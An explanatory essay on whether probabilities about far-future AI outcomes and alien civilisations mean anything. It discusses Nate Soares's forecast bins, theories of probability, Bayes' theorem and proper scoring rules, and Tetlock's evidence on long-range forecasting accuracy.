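# Can reasoning about far-future AI and alien civilisations yield meaningful probabilities?

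## What is the dispute about?

Writers on the long-term future of humanity sometimes assign probabilities to things nobody has observed, such as how a superintelligence (an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) would behave, whether humans will one day meet an alien civilisation, and how good or bad the universe will be in a billion years. This is most common among people who work on the risks of advanced AI. They argue that a rough percentage states a belief more clearly than a word such as "likely" and makes mistakes easier to find. Their critics consider these forecasts fiction, even with percentages attached.

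Most of the disagreement can be found in one essay and the debate in its comments. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Nate Soares (2022) argued that humanity needs superintelligence to make the most of the universe, but by default will build it badly and ruin the universe. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Rob Bensinger expanded a shorter draft into the essay, drawing on conversations with Soares, and came up with many of its categories.

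### Seven bins and four scenarios

Bensinger asked Soares to sort possible futures into seven bins. Each bin describes the fate of our "universe-shard", the part of the universe that humans could in principle reach. The shard ends at the cosmic event horizon, beyond which the expansion of space puts everything out of reach, or at the defended border of an alien civilisation.

| Bin | What falls into it |
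|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value comes about |
| Weak Utopia | The future falls further short than that, but is at least as good as a shard full of glorious, merely human civilisations whose people lead safer and more satisfying lives than ours |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as a shard full of lives like that of a fairly happy person around 2022 |
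| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, no worse than an empty shard, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value with little or no conscious experience, for instance a shard full of tiny molecular squiggles |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty shard, but short of the worst |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

Soares assigned probabilities to these bins four times, once for each of four scenarios. In "ASI-boosted humans" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), people solve every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In "unboosted humans", they never develop advanced AI or radically amplify their own intelligence. Soares finds this so implausible that he has to imagine someone running our world as a simulation and intervening to stop them. In "ASI-boosted aliens", a random alien species that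 survived its own AI arrives tomorrow and rearranges the shard to suit its goals. In "misaligned AI", humans build and deploy a superintelligence whose goals differ from those they would want it to have. He ranks the scenarios in roughly that order, from best to worst, with large drops in value between them. He is much less sure that random aliens would do worse than unboosted humans than that misaligned AI would do worse than either.

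Soares also gives 4:1 odds that aliens or an alien-built AI would eventually overpower humanity if humans could never build superintelligence. He guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He repeatedly warns that all his figures are rough, unstable and off the cuff, calls them "ass numbers", and says that no quantitative model produced them. He expects that on reflection he would find some of them inconsistent, but he doesn't know which way he would correct them. He includes them because he thinks an unstable number is more informative than "likely" or "unlikely".

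Readers had trouble with the essay's categories before anyone got to the numbers. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, started filling in probabilities but stopped because the categories depend on "value", which the essay doesn't define. The reader was told to use their own idea of what is good. That is workable, but two people who agree about every physical detail of a future may then put it in different categories, so a gap between their numbers can reflect a disagreement about facts, ethics, or both. The reader complained that this combined two questions. Someone else objected that aligned superintelligence is good by definition and misaligned superintelligence bad by definition, which would leave nothing to estimate. That is nearly right for the aligned case, which serves mostly as a baseline, but the misaligned case still leaves something to estimate because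 it covers everything from a mediocre future to an atrocious one.

### The quarrel in the comments

The fiercest critic in the comments objected to the probabilities themselves, not the definitions, and in particular to Soares's 90% on the claim that fewer than 1% of a large batch of random superintelligences would be conscious. The critic wrote that nobody has observed even one superintelligence, let alone hundreds, and nobody can measure consciousness, so there is nothing from which to build a model. Nor, the critic argued, can anyone predict alien encounters 100 to 500 million years away. The critic granted that anyone can divide a subject into categories, such as human-level and superhuman AI, existent and non-existent aliens, or "grabby" aliens and others ("grabby" is the economist Robin Hanson's word for expansionist civilisations, which spread through space and visibly change what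 they occupy). But the critic considered assigning probabilities to those categories equivalent to writing fanfiction.

The essay's defenders replied that fiction follows one course of events, whereas Soares lays out the range of possibilities and says how much he believes in each. They also said that his 90% describes his own state of mind. In their view, he is pretty sure, based on various intuitions, and the number lets other people see how sure.

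The critic rejected the second reply, arguing that someone may one day find a way to measure consciousness, and that the supposedly subjective statement will then turn out to have been right or wrong. Both sides have a point. A credence belongs to a person, but even a subjective credence is about something that may be true or false. People can also reasonably say how strongly they hold a belief that could turn out wrong. Most of the disagreement is about whether Soares is justified in being 90% sure rather than 50% or 99%, which neither point settles.

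The comparison with fiction has also been made in Scientific American. In *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, a novelist argues that prediction consists of studying history, looking closely at the present, and guessing. Science fiction writers are at least open about the guessing, the argument goes, while professional futurists charge money for their guesses. Soares meets that standard of openness fairly well, since he uses the words "wildly guess". The critic would reply that stating a guess as a percentage makes it look like more than a guess.

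### Credence, conditional probability and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Some credences can be checked against a track record. If a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about ninety of them, her forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The critic read Soares's 90% as a boast that he could make ten claims of similar difficulty and get only one wrong. That is a fair reading of what 90% ought to mean, but nobody can collect the other nine claims about superintelligence and check them.

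A partition divides the possibilities into cases that do not overlap and together leave nothing out. Credences over a partition must add up to 1, so anyone who wants to put more weight on Weak Dystopia must take it from another case and can expect to be asked which one. A storyteller does not have to make this trade-off. But endless different sets of weights add up to 1, so this requirement alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

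The scenarios, unlike the bins, are conditions. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true; in symbols, P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Soares's row for misaligned AI gives the probability of each bin supposing that humans build a misaligned superintelligence, but not the probability that they build one. His odds on whether many advanced alien species are sentient are also conditional, because they assume that his models contain no huge mistakes. He gives a one-in-four chance that the models do contain huge mistakes, and he declines to give a distribution for that case.

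People easily lose track of the conditions attached to a probability. In *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case against building superintelligence, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response in the near term. Suppose someone accepts 90% on that condition, thinks there is a 40% chance that governments do respond aggressively, and believes that such a response would lower the risk to 20%. (The last two figures are invented.) Their overall probability of extinction is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, but a listener who misses the condition would think it was 90%.

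More recent work on the far future relies on the same device. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays on how to improve the long-run future, distinguishes "Surviving" from "Flourishing". Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, part of that series, defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century. It defines Flourishing as the expected value of the future if we survive, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Someone who thinks Surviving is close to its maximum and Flourishing is well below its maximum has more to gain by working on Flourishing.

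Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a credence when evidence comes in. Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 10% that a certain type of planet carries life. This is her prior, her credence before she takes the evidence into account. She then detects a gas that would appear on 80% of the living planets of this type and on 5% of the lifeless ones. Picture a thousand such planets. On her view 100 of them carry life and 80 of those show the gas, while 900 are lifeless and 45 of those show it. Of the 125 planets with the gas, then, 80 carry life, and her posterior, the credence after the evidence, is 80/125, or 64%. In general, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

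$$P(H|E) = \frac{P(E|H)\,P(H)}{P(E|H)\,P(H) + P(E|\text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$$

If lifeless planets also showed the gas 80% of the time, the astronomer's estimate would stay at 10%. Evidence that both hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change their probabilities, however much of it there is. The same problem may arise with AI. Someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who expects institutions to cope may both find today's world just as they would have predicted, in which case more news about it won't bring their estimates closer. The prior matters too. Under the original assumptions about the gas, an astronomer who started at 1% would have reached only about 14%. When evidence is thin, most of the answer comes from the prior.

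People often estimate these probabilities from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how frequently a new event will occur. An insurer setting a driver's premium, for example, can use data on millions of other drivers. For superintelligence, the possible reference classes suggest different levels of risk, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which one to use. Past technologies that frightened people and past prophecies of the end of the world suggest a low risk, while the fate of many other species after humans spread across the globe suggests a high one.

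### Three complaints that come apart

The critic in the comments conflated three claims: that there are no data, that the time horizon is too long, and that the numbers mislead readers. One can accept any of these and reject the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

The complaint about data is correct about frequencies, since nobody has a sample of superintelligences or alien civilisations. Soares himself remarks how hard it is to be confident about evolved minds, in either direction, from a sample of one. But people can sometimes predict a thing they have never seen if they understand the mechanism behind it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations from the motion of Uranus had put it. Soares also argues from mechanisms. He says, for instance, that evolution shaped aliens by processes more like the ones that shaped us, so their values should overlap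 with ours more than those of a machine trained by present methods. However, Newton's theory of gravity had passed a century and a half of tests before astronomers used it to find Neptune, and theories about the values of unbuilt minds have passed far fewer. The weak point is therefore the theory, and the lack of a sample matters mainly because it leaves so little to test the theory against.

The claim that the numbers mislead is about their effect on readers, so it could be true even if every number in the essay were reasonable. The critic fears that people will anchor on 90% and build their own beliefs on it, and that a line saying "this is speculative" does nothing to prevent this. Someone could test that by giving different groups the essay with percentages or with words only, with and without the warnings, and then asking what they believe after reading it and how firmly. The comparison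 with words matters most because "very unlikely" also misleads people. One reader takes it to mean one in ten and another one in a thousand, and neither finds out that they disagree.

### Decades, ten thousand years, hundreds of millions of years

The remaining issue is how the length of the horizon affects prediction. *Why I'm skeptical of longtermism*, a post against the view that influencing the far future should be a moral priority, uses the example of a heavy rock placed on the ground in the middle of nowhere. You can be fairly confident that the rock will be there tomorrow, and probably next year. But the post argues that you should have almost no confidence about where it will be in a million years, because the world is chaotic and the range of possible futures widens with time. This argument is hard to fault when applied to the rock's exact position, but it is weaker for coarser questions,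 since the rock, or the dust it has become, will almost certainly still be in the Solar System. How far ahead we can predict therefore depends on the question, and "the far future" covers at least three horizons on which the answers differ.

The shortest timescales in the dispute are decades. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* finds a serious chance that AI far smarter than humans will arrive within a decade, while *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy chapter, concludes that we lack sufficient reason to think we are close to a superintelligence that could solve major human problems. This disagreement is large, but many participants will live to see who was right, and they can also check how earlier forecasts over similar spans turned out.

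Ten thousand years is about twice as long as anyone has kept written records. Some physical quantities are easy to predict over such a span. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so about three-quarters of a buried kilogram will remain. It is harder to predict whether anyone will have dug it up, or will be able to read the warning sign, because that depends on languages, states and technologies that may not descend from any that exist today. No forecaster will live to find out whether a 10,000-year forecast was right, and there is no record of a literate civilisation over that long a period.

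Soares puts the nearest aliens' home more than 100 million light-years away and expects any meeting with them to be hundreds of millions of years off. On that timescale, physics and astronomy can still inform predictions about stars and how fast anything can travel, but human history is almost no help, because our species is only some 300,000 years old.

His numbers for misaligned AI are awkward because they link a cause that might arrive within decades, a badly aimed superintelligence, to an outcome in the very distant future. He is grading the state of everything within reach for as long as there is anything to use. Such a forecast makes sense only if the early event settles the late one. If a superintelligence takes permanent control and keeps its goals, another hundred million years adds little uncertainty, and the hard part is forecasting this century. If its control can slip or its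 goals can drift, the outcome becomes harder to predict the further ahead he looks, and he is left guessing.

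## What could make a probability about the far future meaningful?

When Soares assigns 90% credence to the claim that hardly any superintelligences would be conscious, the number could describe how often something happens, how strongly the evidence supports a claim, or how he would bet. Philosophers have built a theory of probability on each of these ideas. The theories mostly agree about dice and insurance, but they disagree about events that happen only once and bets that nobody will be alive to settle.

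### Probability as frequency

The simplest theory equates a probability with a proportion. If a coin lands heads in 503 out of 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads in that series is 0.503. This theory has problems when the series is short. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), points out that a coin tossed only once lands heads either 100% or 0% of the time, however biased it is. The future of everything humans can reach also happens only once, so on this theory the probability of a Strong Utopia is either 0 or 1.

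Some frequentists reply that a probability is the proportion we would approach if the series went on forever. Richard von Mises, who gave this idea a strict form, accepted that it leaves out single events. He wrote that "probability of death", when it refers to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". We could try to give single events a probability by imagining history rerun from today over and over, but we would have to decide what stays the same in each run. If every particle starts in the same place and physics is deterministic, every run ends the same way and the probability is again 0 or 1. If only some broad features stay the same, the probability depends on which ones. Hájek has the same problem with his own chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he counts himself among men, non-smokers, or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname.

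Under the frequency theory, it matters less that no one will be there to observe the outcome, since a proportion can exist without anyone counting it. The theory even suits some claims about aliens quite well. For example, Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If there are many such species, that proportion has a right answer, although we may never learn it.

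### Probability as support from evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), took probability to be a relation between a claim and a body of knowledge. The same claim can be probable given what one person knows and improbable given what another knows. In the second chapter, he argues that knowing our evidence *h* supports a claim *p* to degree *a* entitles us to believe *p* to that degree, even though we don't know that *p* is true.

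This theory has no difficulty with events that happen only once or with an empty future. The evidence in a murder case can point strongly to one suspect even if nobody ever finds out who did it. Similarly, Soares's 90% would already be correct or incorrect, depending on what today's evidence supports. It could be correct even if most superintelligences turned out to be conscious, because good evidence sometimes misleads.

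It is hard to find out what the evidence supports. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that Keynes's view implies that if two people in similar circumstances believe something to different degrees, at least one of them is mistaken. Ramsey doubted that the probability relations Keynes described existed. "I do not perceive them," he wrote, in a passage that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*. He also attacked Keynes's view that some probabilities have no numerical value, as Gerrard (2023) notes in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*. If Keynes was right about that, there may be no percentage for Soares to find.

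Rudolf Carnap later tried to calculate the support that evidence gives. Suppose there are *k* kinds of thing, and we have observed *s* things, of which *s<sub>j</sub>* were of kind *j*. Carnap's formula for the probability that the next one will be of kind *j* is

$$\frac{s_j + \lambda/k}{s + \lambda}$$

where λ is a positive number that fixes how slowly we learn from experience. Imagine that technological species come in three kinds, and that the only one we have observed, our own, is of the first kind. If λ is 0.3, the probability that the next species will be of the first kind is 1.1/1.3, or about 85%. If λ is 3, it is 50%, and if λ is 30, it is about 35%. Had we observed a thousand species, all of the first kind, all three values of λ would give at least 98%. Hájek reports that critics thought any particular choice of λ arbitrary, and that Carnap himself came to allow a whole range of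 values. The arbitrariness does little harm when there are plenty of data. With a sample of one, λ determines most of the answer.

Some philosophers still defend evidential probability without a formula like Carnap's. Timothy Williamson, for example, starts from how plausible each hypothesis is before any investigation and then conditions on everything we know. He declines to give a procedure for measuring these probabilities. He may be right that a vague concept can be useful, but without such a procedure, two people who disagree about whether the evidence supports 90% or 50% have no agreed way of finding out.

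### Probability as a degree of belief

Ramsey proposed measuring belief through action, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar idea. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. If you would be willing either to buy or to sell that ticket for 90p, your credence in the claim is 90%.

This definition works for events that happen once, and it also explains why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 90% that humans will meet aliens and 30% that they won't. She'll pay 90p for a ticket on the first claim and 30p for one on the second. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends £1.20 to win £1 and loses 20p whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. People whose credences obey the rules are coherent, and nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

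Bets about the end of the world are harder to interpret. Hájek recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. We can infer little about his credence from the price he paid, since he would have had no use for the winnings. A bet on survival is more informative. Ignoring interest, someone who is 80% sure that humanity will survive the next thirty years, and who expects to be alive to spend the money, might pay up to £80 now for £100 then. But neither side could collect on a bet about the next 10,000 years.

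There are two ways around this. One is to ask which odds you would consider fair to both sides, even if nobody places the bet. You can imagine that the answer is in a sealed envelope to be opened tomorrow, and ask whether you would rather win a prize if the claim is true or if you draw a red ball from an urn in which 90 of the 100 balls are red. The other is to look at real decisions, since Ramsey thought that every decision is in a sense a bet. A government that pays to bury nuclear waste deeper is betting taxpayers' money on what people might dig up thousands of years from now. Its choice can reveal something about its beliefs, although nobody will ever settle the bet.

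So Soares's 90% does mean something on this theory. The theory doesn't tell us whether 90% is any good.

### How to grade a probability

Ramsey proposed judging the habits that produce our beliefs. A habit has a record across many cases, even though each belief it produces may be about only one. He imagined a person who habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. The best credence for that person to have about a given yellow toadstool, he suggested, is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

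Calibration applies the same idea to a forecaster's whole record. But calibration alone isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every morning. Another says 90% on half the mornings, when it rains nine times in ten, and 10% on the others, when it rains one time in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps you decide whether to take an umbrella.

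A proper scoring rule takes account of both. It is a way of grading forecasts under which people get the best expected score by stating their real credence. Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two best-known rules are

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

$$\text{Logarithmic score} = -\left[\,o \ln p + (1-o)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

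Lower scores are better on both, and we average them over many forecasts. The forecaster who always says 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, and the one with the useful forecasts averages 0.09.

To see why it pays to be honest, take a forecaster who is really 70% sure of rain and is deciding what to announce. These are the scores she should expect:

| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
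|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

She does best under both rules by saying 70%, but this isn't true of every rule. If we graded her by the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, her expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*, and she would do best by saying 100%.

Both formulas need a value for *o*, so nobody can score a forecast that never resolves. If Soares's 90% forecast never resolves, its Brier score is either 0.01 or 0.81, and we won't learn which. Using the score that he himself expects, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, would give the most dogmatic people the best scores, because a forecaster's own expected score is always *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks to zero, the best possible score, as *p* approaches 0 or 1. Comparing his forecast with the average of other people's would measure conformity.

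We can detect one kind of mistake without knowing the outcome. The person with credences of 90% and 30% in meeting and not meeting aliens gets a total Brier score of 0.10 if the meeting happens and 1.30 if it doesn't. With credences of 80% and 20%, she would have got 0.08 or 1.28, which is lower, and therefore better, either way. The philosopher James M. Joyce, generalising a theorem of de Finetti's, proved that such an improvement always exists for anyone whose credences are incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. So we can criticise a forecast about the year 12,000 today if it is incoherent, but we can't do the same if it is coherent.

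### Scott Alexander's defence

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues that people should give probabilities for events that never repeat, including the destruction of humanity by AI. His first argument is that words are too imprecise. Humans are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda would require them to overturn known physics. We could invent more phrases for degrees of unlikelihood, but percentages already give us a hundred options. Space agencies would plan differently for a 5% chance of a Mars landing than for a 25% chance, though both are "unlikely".

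He also argues that a probability needn't show how much its author knows, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. For example, the probability of heads is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. His argument is reasonable, but the amount of evidence affects how much the probability should change when more arrives. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is still about 50% for the coin known to be fair. For the other coin, if every degree of bias was considered equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. It is therefore worth finding out how easily new evidence would change a far-future forecast.

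Alexander's best argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record. Suppose they give a president a 17% chance of being impeached. When they give events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, and they raise or lower the number as relevant news comes in. An oil trader would make more money in the long run by relying on their number than by picking one at random. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of impeachment. If philosophers object to calling it a probability, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

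But Alexander then gives "shmrobabilities" of 66% for humans landing on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100, and says we should treat all three numbers exactly like probability estimates. Samotsvety's 17% was backed by a long record of forecasts that people could check, but Alexander offers no such record for the other two. We can be certain only that his 20% fits into a coherent set of beliefs, as long as he gives 80% to the alternative, and coherence is easy to achieve. Hájek notes that a theory that asks only for coherence and proper updating permits beliefs "that we would normally call crazy", such as complete certainty that a particular sentence rules the universe. One person could be 99% sure that the universe will be full of happy people in a billion years while another is 99% sure that it will be empty, and no bookmaker could exploit either of them.

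Critics can make this point without believing that all probabilities are frequencies. In the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, the hosts reply to all five of his arguments but say they aren't defending frequentism as a philosophy, and they stress making assumptions explicit. They also dispute what he says about 50%, for example that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. That figure depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone equally ignorant who asked whether AI will destroy the world, improve it, or leave it much the same could arrive at one in three by the same reasoning.

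Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the best way to state a lightly held opinion. His argument about language supports stating such opinions as numbers, but it doesn't give other people a reason to share them.

### Four tests

Much of the dispute about far-future probabilities comes from people using different standards for what makes a number meaningful. Four standards are worth separating, from the weakest to the strongest.

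1. **The number coheres with the person's other beliefs.** Their credences obey the rules of probability, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them.
2. **The number would move with evidence.** The person can name something they might observe that would raise or lower it, and say roughly by how much. Someone with a credence of exactly 0 or 1 fails, because Bayes' theorem never moves a credence away from either.
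3. **The number comes from a method known to be calibrated.** People have scored enough forecasts by the same method, on questions similar enough to this one, to know how often it is right.
4. **Other people have reason to adopt the number.** They would do better by taking it as their own credence than by keeping the one they had.

Hájek describes a precise version of the fourth test. You treat a forecaster as an expert on rain if, on learning only that her probability of rain is *x*, you would adopt *x* yourself:

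$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{her probability of rain} = x) = x$$

Passing the third test doesn't guarantee passing the fourth. The forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but someone who has just seen dark clouds has no reason to adopt her forecast.

A forecast about the distant future can pass all four. For example, the forecast of how much buried plutonium will remain after 10,000 years passes because physicists have tested the law of radioactive decay on many samples over shorter periods. But most of the disputed forecasts rely on theories that nobody has tested this way.

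### What Soares's 90% claims

Soares is 90% confident that fewer than 1% of a batch of random superintelligences would be conscious. The 1% is a frequency among systems, and the 90% is his credence in that claim. He explains in a footnote that the remaining 10% is for doubt about the background theory, so it doesn't mean that he expects one system in ten to be conscious.

We can work out what this implies for a single system drawn at random from the batch. The chance that it is conscious is lowest if none of the systems are conscious when he is right and just 1% are when he is wrong, which gives 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. It is highest if almost 1% are conscious when he is right and all of them are when he is wrong, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 11%. His credence that a randomly chosen superintelligence is conscious should therefore be between 0.1% and 11%. That range is wide, but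 if he said 30%, he would be contradicting himself and would fail the first test.

The critic reads the 90% as nine right answers out of ten, which is correct only as an average. If the ten predictions were independent and Soares were perfectly calibrated, he would get exactly nine right only 39% of the time, and eight or fewer 26% of the time. But predictions about machine consciousness wouldn't be independent. If all ten rested on the same theory of consciousness, and he was 90% sure of that theory, he would have a 90% chance of getting all ten right and a 10% chance of getting all ten wrong. The average would still be nine, but he would never get exactly nine, and checking all ten predictions would teach us little more than checking one.

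The other nine predictions also don't have to be about superintelligence, because calibration groups together everything a person believes with the same confidence. In principle, we could check Soares's other 90% claims about elections, chemistry or next year's AI systems. If only half of those came true, we should trust his 90% on consciousness less. A 90% success rate would be mildly reassuring, but he would have got feedback on elections and chemistry that he can't get on consciousness. The critic is right that the claim still falls well short of the third test.

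In principle, the claim does better on the second test than the critic allows. Suppose, as an invented example, that Soares gives 90% to a theory on which 0.5% of random superintelligences are conscious and 10% to a theory on which half of them are. If someone could measure consciousness and found that the first system they tested was conscious, Soares's credence in the first theory should fall from 90% to about 8%. If the first ten systems were all unconscious, it should instead rise to over 99.9%. His credence would therefore be very sensitive to the right kind of evidence. But as the critic says, nobody can collect that evidence today, so Soares can only update on less direct evidence, such as arguments about what consciousness is and research on human and animal brains. Anyone who wants to pass the second test with such a claim should say which findings would change their mind.

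A reader who finds Soares's reasons for the 90% unconvincing has little cause to defer to the number. Alexander compares reporting an expert's probability of an AI catastrophe to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. In his view, neither is an argument, but we learn from both that people who know the subject have arguments that convinced them. The comparison is reasonable where others have tested the expertise, and climatologists have measurements and models that other scientists can check. Nobody has comparable methods for telling which machines are conscious.

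## How accurate are forecasts made decades ahead?

Researchers must wait 25 years to score a 25-year forecast, so good evidence on long-range accuracy is scarce. Most of what exists comes from political forecasts that looked a few years ahead, one small study that ran for 25 years, and attempts to grade old predictions, which rarely included probabilities.

### Political forecasts over a few years

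The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists in politics and economics and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each specialist made predictions about four countries, two inside their field and two outside it. Tetlock asked, for example, whether the ruling party would keep its majority, growth would speed up or defence spending would rise. Most questions had three possible answers, so someone guessing at random (Tetlock's "dart-throwing chimp") would be right a third of the time. A tougher baseline was to assume that each outcome would occur as often as it had in the past.

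The specialists in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) struggled to beat people from other fields, or forecasts based on past frequencies, when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Reviewers often exaggerated how badly the specialists had done. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the book did not show that experts were no better than chance.

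People also cite the book for the claim that expert accuracy falls to chance within five years. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance". While writing *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller drop than he had expected. The table converts those scores into rough percentages, using Tetlock's guide to reading them.

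| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts captured |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The specialists lost about a fifth of their predictive power at the longer range, and the non-specialists lost less. But even over a year or two, both groups failed to predict more than 80% of the variation. Only a few ten-year forecasts and no 25-year ones had come due by 2005, so the book can't settle how accuracy changes over those longer periods.

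Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions that closed within six months. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from an unpublished report on the project's longer questions. In that chart, ordinary participants' forecasts made about a year before a question closed were on the correct side of 50% about as often as random guesses would be. The project's best forecasters, called superforecasters, did much better, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. How quickly accuracy falls therefore depends partly on who is forecasting.

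### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for longer-range forecasts. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters, and in 1997 another 34, how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. He counted people as experts on a topic if they had spent a large part of their career on it or had written about it. The others were well-educated generalists. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

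The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" column shows the score from assigning every case a probability equal to the frequency later observed. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

| Question | Horizon | How often it happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
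| New nuclear powers | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts forecast better than the non-experts. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to the ones that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. They also raised fewer false alarms, since the cases they put above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. Experts on borders were not measurably more accurate than non-experts.

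All the scores get worse with time, partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, and rare events are easy to score well on. A fairer measure of skill is how much forecasters improve on the base rate. Compared with using the base rate alone, the border forecasts cut the error by about a third at five and ten years but only by about a tenth at 25. The nuclear experts cut it by about two-thirds at ten years and by about half at 25.

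The study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence that anyone can forecast politics decades ahead, but it is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' advantage at spotting proliferators is based on three countries. The main significance tests also treat the three horizons for each case as separate data points, although a country that tests a bomb within ten years has necessarily done so within 25. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, which led them to give 0% in 65% of cases. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they accept that a sceptic can call this biasing the test in the forecasters' favour.

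They also checked whether people understood how risk accumulates. If an event has a constant and independent chance *f* of happening each year, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^T$$

so a 1% annual risk comes to about 63% over a century. Most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. This kind of error is worth looking for in far-future forecasts because we can find it without waiting for the outcome.

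In 1997 Tetlock also asked experts and non-experts how likely it was that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. For the first ten years, experts gave an average of 5% and non-experts 13%. For the full century, the averages were 40% and 42%, so close that favouring the group with the better record so far would barely change our estimate for 2097. The experts' better score to date also depends on a single run of history. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, at 0.85 to 0.73.

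### Why old predictions are hard to grade

People made many predictions in the 1960s and 1970s about the year 2000. Muehlhauser hoped to learn from them without waiting decades to test new ones, but he concluded that there was very little to learn.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check for accuracy. A 1964 forecast expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Another from that year expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make that true in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

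Precise predictions can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans who would be 14 or older in 2000. The two sources graders found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

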